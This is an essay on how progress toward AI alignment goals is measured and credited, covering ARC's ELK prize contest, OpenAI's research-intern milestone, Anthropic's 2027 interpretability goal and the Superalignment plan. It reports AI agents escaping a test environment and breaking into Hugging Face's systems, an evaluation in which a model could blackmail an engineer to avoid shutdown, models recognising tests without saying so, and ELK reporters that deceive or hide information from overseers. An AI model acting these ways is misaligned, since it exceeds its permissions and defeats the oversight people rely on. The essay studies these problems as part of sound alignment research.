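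The last part of the method is to keep looking for flaws in the task and replace it when it no longer measures progress toward the goal. A lie detector that only notices a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The researcher should then write a harder test, even though her scores will fall.

Marks wants a metric that a whole field can work to improve on for years. A proxy task may serve one project for a month, which leaves less time for people to learn its loopholes. However, projects with different tasks are hard to compare, and a team that may replace its own task will be tempted to decide that the one it is failing was a bad one. Setting the time limit in advance and involving an outsider help with this temptation, but they depend on the team's honesty in a way that a shared test does not.

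### Using tasks only at the end

Jack Lindsey, whose team of five at Anthropic ran the experiments that suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, works differently. His team starts with an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries whatever might be informative until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful for finding one, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

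Google DeepMind's researchers regard his team as unusually successful at this. They think its strengths justify looser rules, but that many of their readers lack them. Both teams agree that an insight needs some check against reality. They disagree about whether researchers should also use that check to choose the next experiment, and a few successful projects from one very good team aren't enough to answer that question for other teams.

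Ngo criticised the DeepMind approach too, although he called it more principled than much of the field. He argued that asking how a project will be useful within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton could hardly have predicted how his mechanics would be used. He thinks a generation of safety researchers has settled for small improvements and stopped trying to solve the problem. One commenter replied that some people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens that way. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven the development of AI, and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers had tried to understand cognition in the field's early decades, but set that aside when deep learning let them improve scores instead.

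Both sides of this argument appeal to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Ngo relies on Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which new concepts replace old ones. A supporter of proxy tasks quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms win acceptance by solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. The two ideas are more compatible than the argument suggests, because researchers can find new concepts through free exploration and still have to show that those concepts help solve problems people cared about beforehand.

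The DeepMind team concedes that the most valuable discoveries might come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of such work the field needs. It still recommends more practical work at the margin, because it expects researchers to be drawn to curiosity-driven projects anyway.

### How good is expert judgement?

Anyone who rejects indicators has to rely on people's judgement of which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure how consistent that judgement is. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton could then compare one pair's preferences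 with those of the other pair, who had not heard the first pair's discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about, but still near chance for those made with medium or weak confidence.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. They picked a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the opposite pair and checked how often the same proposal scored higher. If they count only cases where one other researcher scored both proposals, the figure is 83%, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

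The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 judges choosing at random would typically score about 60% on a test this small. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It apparently got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told judges not to focus on this. When the models weren't shown the question, they scored 17 percentage points higher on those 18 pairs.

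Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the study can't reliably rank the models.

Readers of the online post about *TASTE* questioned whether the comparison with people was fair. The researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't, and without discussion the researchers hardly agreed either. One author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

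For the dispute between Marks and Ngo, the 53% matters more than any model's score. The 77% comes from pairs selected because somebody saw a large difference and felt sure of it. A funder often has to choose between proposals that look about equally good, and in such cases these researchers' preferences barely predicted one another's. Ngo could fairly reply that he was talking about great scientists developing their own ideas over years, and that judging a machine-written proposal in ten minutes is a different task. But few researchers are great scientists, and alignment funding depends on many quick judgements like these.

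Agreement also isn't correctness. Suppose each expert independently picks the truly better proposal with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77% fits p = 0.13 as well as it fits p = 0.87. If p is 0.13, the experts usually agree because they share a mistake, such as faith in a fashionable technique that doesn't work. Only carrying out the proposed research could distinguish the two cases, and nobody has done that. A model that reached 77% on TASTE would have learned to predict these researchers' preferences, including the mistaken ones.

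### Judging judgement by results

Some researchers have tried to measure research taste without polling experts. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how quickly they accumulate citations. This still measures popularity among experts, because citations reflect what other researchers decided to build on.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results instead. A model receives a fixed problem in AI development and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. The model is scored on how much computing it needs to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each of eight tasks, though with so few tasks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. Even with experimental results, the choice of indicator matters a great deal. Leading models' performance has doubled about every 3 months since December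 2025 when measured by efficiency, but it doubles every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, when measured by the final score they reach.

TasteVal shows that models can have excellent judgement about experiments once somebody has chosen the problem and the measure of success. Human guidance may then add little. Anthropic found that its automated alignment researchers did no better on measurable failures when they started with ideas from experienced people. Marks and Ngo disagree about the earlier step of choosing what to work on, which TasteVal excludes by design.

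The recorded discussions in the TASTE study suggest where indicators could help with that choice. About 23% of the disagreements came from different predictions, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and an experiment could settle many of these. Another 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, which no test score will resolve. When two experts disagree, a funder could start by asking each what result would change their mind.

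## How has partial credit been given for real alignment goals?

Funders and companies have to decide what to pay for and what to announce as progress before researchers have agreed on which indicators are valid. Their rules for these decisions vary widely.

### Paying for ideas that might still fail

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, offered prizes for work on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The aim is to get an AI model to answer honestly when a question has a clear answer and the model knows it. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief puts up a screen showing the diamond still in place. The AI knows that the diamond has gone, but the people see nothing wrong.

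Suppose researchers train a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions about what the AI system knows. The reporter might learn to translate that knowledge into answers, in which case it would report the theft, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe and answer that the diamond is safe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them.

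In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposed training methods even if they didn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC tested each proposal by trying to describe a possible situation in which the method would fail, which it called a counterexample. To win, a method had to get past every counterexample on ARC's list. ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that it could defeat only with a new counterexample, and $50,000 for one that it hadn't considered before and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

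ARC raised the standard during the contest. It paid four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals and added counterexamples to those proposals to its list. When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample that later entrants also had to address. An idea that would have won money early in the contest could therefore win nothing later, which makes sense for a funder that wants to pay only for new information.

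In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on its board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

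ARC used its judgement to decide which proposals won prizes and which got honourable mentions. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system, since true answers should be useful. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words. It thought a reporter could almost always do this, so proposals that failed to prevent it got only honourable mentions. Other entrants prevented it by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that invents a plausible world and hides information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This objection required a substantially more pessimistic assumption, so those entrants won prizes.

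In the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results*, the organisers said that the number and quality of entries had surprised them, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples they hadn't seen. But most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the organisers had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. They also admitted that they had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

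A prize was good evidence that ARC had needed a new counterexample, but not that a solution was closer, because nobody knew how many counterexamples remained. This matters less if the contest was mainly meant to teach and recruit people, since a clever proposal that fails can still identify somebody worth hiring. ARC gave helping newcomers understand the problem as a major purpose, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging people to enter, describes finding potential staff as the main one.

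The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on what it called an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), so progress had led to another unsolved problem. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues still cited ELK as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise, unlike the failures their agents could measure and reduce.

### OpenAI's research intern

Unlike ARC, which judged other people's work, OpenAI set its own goal and judged whether it had met that goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Neither phrase includes a threshold for deciding whether the goal has been met.

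On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the evidence concerned how heavily researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at list prices. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. These numbers measure activity, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hadn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces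 3.1 times as much science.

The agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them is more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results, and by that measure the rate generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those are the longest tasks OpenAI discusses in the text of its announcement, although its definition includes tasks of several days. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. If it completes one such task in three, people could reasonably disagree about whether it "can" do them.

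OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

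These figures are consistent with the September announcement, because an intern working under human direction is allowed some help. But OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

To see roughly how large that effect would have to be, suppose agents' success rates stay at 80% on monitoring tasks and 20% on coding tasks. If 5% of the delegated tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. If monitoring rises to 43% of the tasks, the overall rate is 0.43 × 80% + 0.57 × 20% ≈ 46%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, so the agents probably did improve. OpenAI could settle this by reporting the success rate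 on a fixed mix of tasks.

Its researchers find the agents useful. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

### Credit for capability or for alignment?

These measurements would have been the same if the agents had been misaligned. In July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were approaching the milestone, some of them escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The incident didn't count against the goal because OpenAI's definition of a research intern didn't require the agents to stay within their permissions.

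Reaching the milestone therefore earns credit for capability. OpenAI connects it to alignment by pointing out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, as in the Superalignment plan. But such a researcher has to be trustworthy as well as capable, and if its trustworthiness falls behind its capability, milestones like the intern increase the overall danger.

In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not assume alignment would keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the same day that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

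There is also a little evidence about which kind of research benefits first from AI help. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra by talking with the company's coding agent. Researchers working on safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people. A few interviews about two models can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that alignment research is getting more than its share of the help. The time people at OpenAI spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, which shows a real commitment but doesn't measure results.

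OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI could make it partly an alignment goal by reporting success rates on alignment tasks separately and requiring a low rate of unauthorised actions. It would have to choose the target rates before seeing the results.

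### Interpretability by 2027

Anthropic's best-known interpretability goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated this goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated his larger hopes separately from the 2027 goal, which could easily be mistaken for a promise to understand AI models completely. His long-run aspiration is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability can reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). So either the 2027 goal is less demanding than the brain scan, or Anthropic was aiming to succeed at least three years earlier than Amodei forecast.

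Almost every word of the goal needs a definition before anyone can score it:

| Term | A lenient reading | A strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Tools that read a model's internal states, used alongside any others | Those tools alone |
| Reliably | Finds the problem in more than half of attempts | Finds it almost every time, with few false alarms |
| Most | More than half of a fixed list | More than half of all the problems the model has |
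| Model problems | Flaws that researchers planted | Flaws that arose by themselves in the newest models |
| By 2027 | Before the end of 2027 | Before the start of 2027 |

Nobody can score the strict reading of "most", because the total would have to include problems that nobody has discovered. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at 3% or less. But this share measures how many concepts have been found, and a tool might still detect most problems if those concepts are the ones involved in them.

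The evidence since then is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the optimism of 2023 faded by 2024 and 2025, as different teams produced different maps of the same model and attempts at practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. In AuditBench, the 2026 test with planted behaviours, an agent with interpretability tools succeeded in fewer than half of its runs even on the easiest group of models. That falls short of the lenient reading of "reliably", although a more capable agent might have done better with the same tools.

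Other results are more encouraging. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it with *natural language autoencoders*, which translate a model's activations into English. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but the translations included "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), the translations showed unspoken recognition of a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never said it was being tested. Nobody had planted this recognition in the model, and reading its answers would not have revealed it.

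Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction, moving away from its long-standing agenda of fully understanding models by breaking them into parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This brings it closer to the 2027 goal as worded, since detecting problems doesn't require a complete explanation of the model.

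The models are changing too, so a tool could improve every year and still detect a smaller share of the problems in the newest model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As of early December 2026, the goal has not been met, and the strict reading of the date leaves less than a month. The lenient reading gives Anthropic another year, but it would need to say what it will count.

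### Worked example: scoring the Superalignment plan

The Superalignment plan had a July 2027 deadline and five named parts, so people can score it in several ways. The marks below are illustrative judgements based on the evidence as of December 2026.

All-or-nothing scoring gives the plan 1 if somebody has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by the deadline, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's test of success was evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Pachocki's statement alone shows that the community isn't convinced, so the provisional score is 0. The score becomes final in seven months.

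*Credit for each part.* A part gets 1 if some method has worked in a published experiment, and the score is the average.

One rule gives credit only for results outside the test setting. A part gets a score of 1 if some method has helped a company find or fix a problem that nobody had planted in a model the company was developing.

| Part | Worked in an experiment | Worked outside the test setting |
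|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 1: debate helped human judges | 0: the main debate experiments used questions with known answers |
| Generalization | 1: students surpassed weak teachers | 0: the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gave a gain within the noise |
| Robustness | 1: automated audits provoked misbehaviour | 1: Anthropic uses such audits to decide what to fix |
| Automated interpretability | 1: AI models explained some neurons and features well | 1: a tool revealed unspoken test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 |
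| Adversarial testing | 1: investigators found a planted goal | 0: success on planted flaws doesn't show that the methods catch natural ones |
| Average | 100% | 40% |

Most of this work took place outside OpenAI. That doesn't matter when judging whether the approach was sound, but only the team's own work should count when judging whether it delivered what it promised. The team's two best-known results, the weak-to-strong experiments and the automatic explanations of neurons, would earn 2 out of 5 for experiments. OpenAI published the explanations in May 2023, two months before it announced the plan, so a strict judge would allow only 1 out of 5. Neither result earns a mark outside the test setting. OpenAI continued alignment research after it dissolved the team, so a judge who credits the whole company might be more generous.

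| Rule | The team's own work | Anyone's work |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, so far | 0% | 0% |
| Each part, in experiments | 20% or 40% | 100% |
| Each part, outside the test setting | 0% | 40% |

The same plan can therefore score anywhere from 0% to 100%, even if everyone agrees on the experimental results. The 100% is the least informative figure in the table because each part earns full marks for one successful experiment, even if later ones failed.

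The 40% could also easily be lower. If "outside the test setting" means that a method made models behave better with real users, a judge would need evidence from real use and might withdraw both marks. If all five parts are necessary, the lowest mark, which is already 0, is a better summary than the average.

The plan's intermediate goal was an automated alignment researcher, and the closest thing to one is the team of agents that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic. They chose failures for which, in their words, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This made the experiment safer and easier to score, but it left out the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise work for which OpenAI most needed a trustworthy automated researcher. A judge could fairly record this goal as met only for measurable failures.

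### What to fix in advance

Most of these disagreements would disappear if whoever set the goal had also written down how to score it. One of Anthropic's lesser-known goals comes closer to specifying its scoring. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic said it would write a report comparing the two sets of findings, and that it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the goal on 6 October, and shows the original wording next to the result.

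The *threshold* here is a comparison with a real rival, which is much easier to check than "intern-level". A threshold also has to be high enough that a tool is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose the goal is to detect "most" of 20 problems, and a tool has a 50% chance of finding each one. The tool will find at least 11, and so meet the goal, 41% of the time. If the threshold is 15, the tool will pass only 2% of the time.

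Anthropic was the *judge* in this case, as OpenAI was for its intern. Bringing in an outsider helps only if the outsider is free to disagree in public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a right of veto weakens even a published review, because readers don't learn about the reviews a company blocks. The reviewers, who work at METR, also based their review solely on Anthropic's own report.

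The rule should name the *evidence* that will count, including the tests, the mix of tasks and how much human help is allowed. OpenAI's announcement could draw on usage, surveys, experiments and success rates, and a company with that many measurements can usually find some that have improved. The *date* should be a specific day, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

People often forget to say how abandoned parts of a plan should be scored. If a team finishes two parts, drops the other three and averages over what remains, its score rises from 40% to 100%. But dropping a part can be the right decision, and a rule that always punishes it will keep people working on ideas that have failed. The forecasting question *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, whose author is also its judge, covers this case explicitly. The answer is "no" if somebody solves ELK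 in a practical way, or if researchers identify a much simpler subproblem as the one that matters and move to that. This is reasonable for a forecast about what researchers will still need to solve. For awarding credit, it would be better to record "solved" and "replaced" separately, because a team can replace a problem without solving anything.

A scorable version of Amodei's goal might read as follows. By 31 December 2027, auditors using only tools that read a model's internal states will detect at least 15 of 20 problems in Anthropic's newest model, each in at least nine of ten attempts, and will raise a false alarm on no more than one in ten clean models. An outside organisation will choose the problems, including some that nobody planted, and publish the result whatever it is. Anthropic may not remove a problem from the list, and any that the auditors stop looking for will count as missed.
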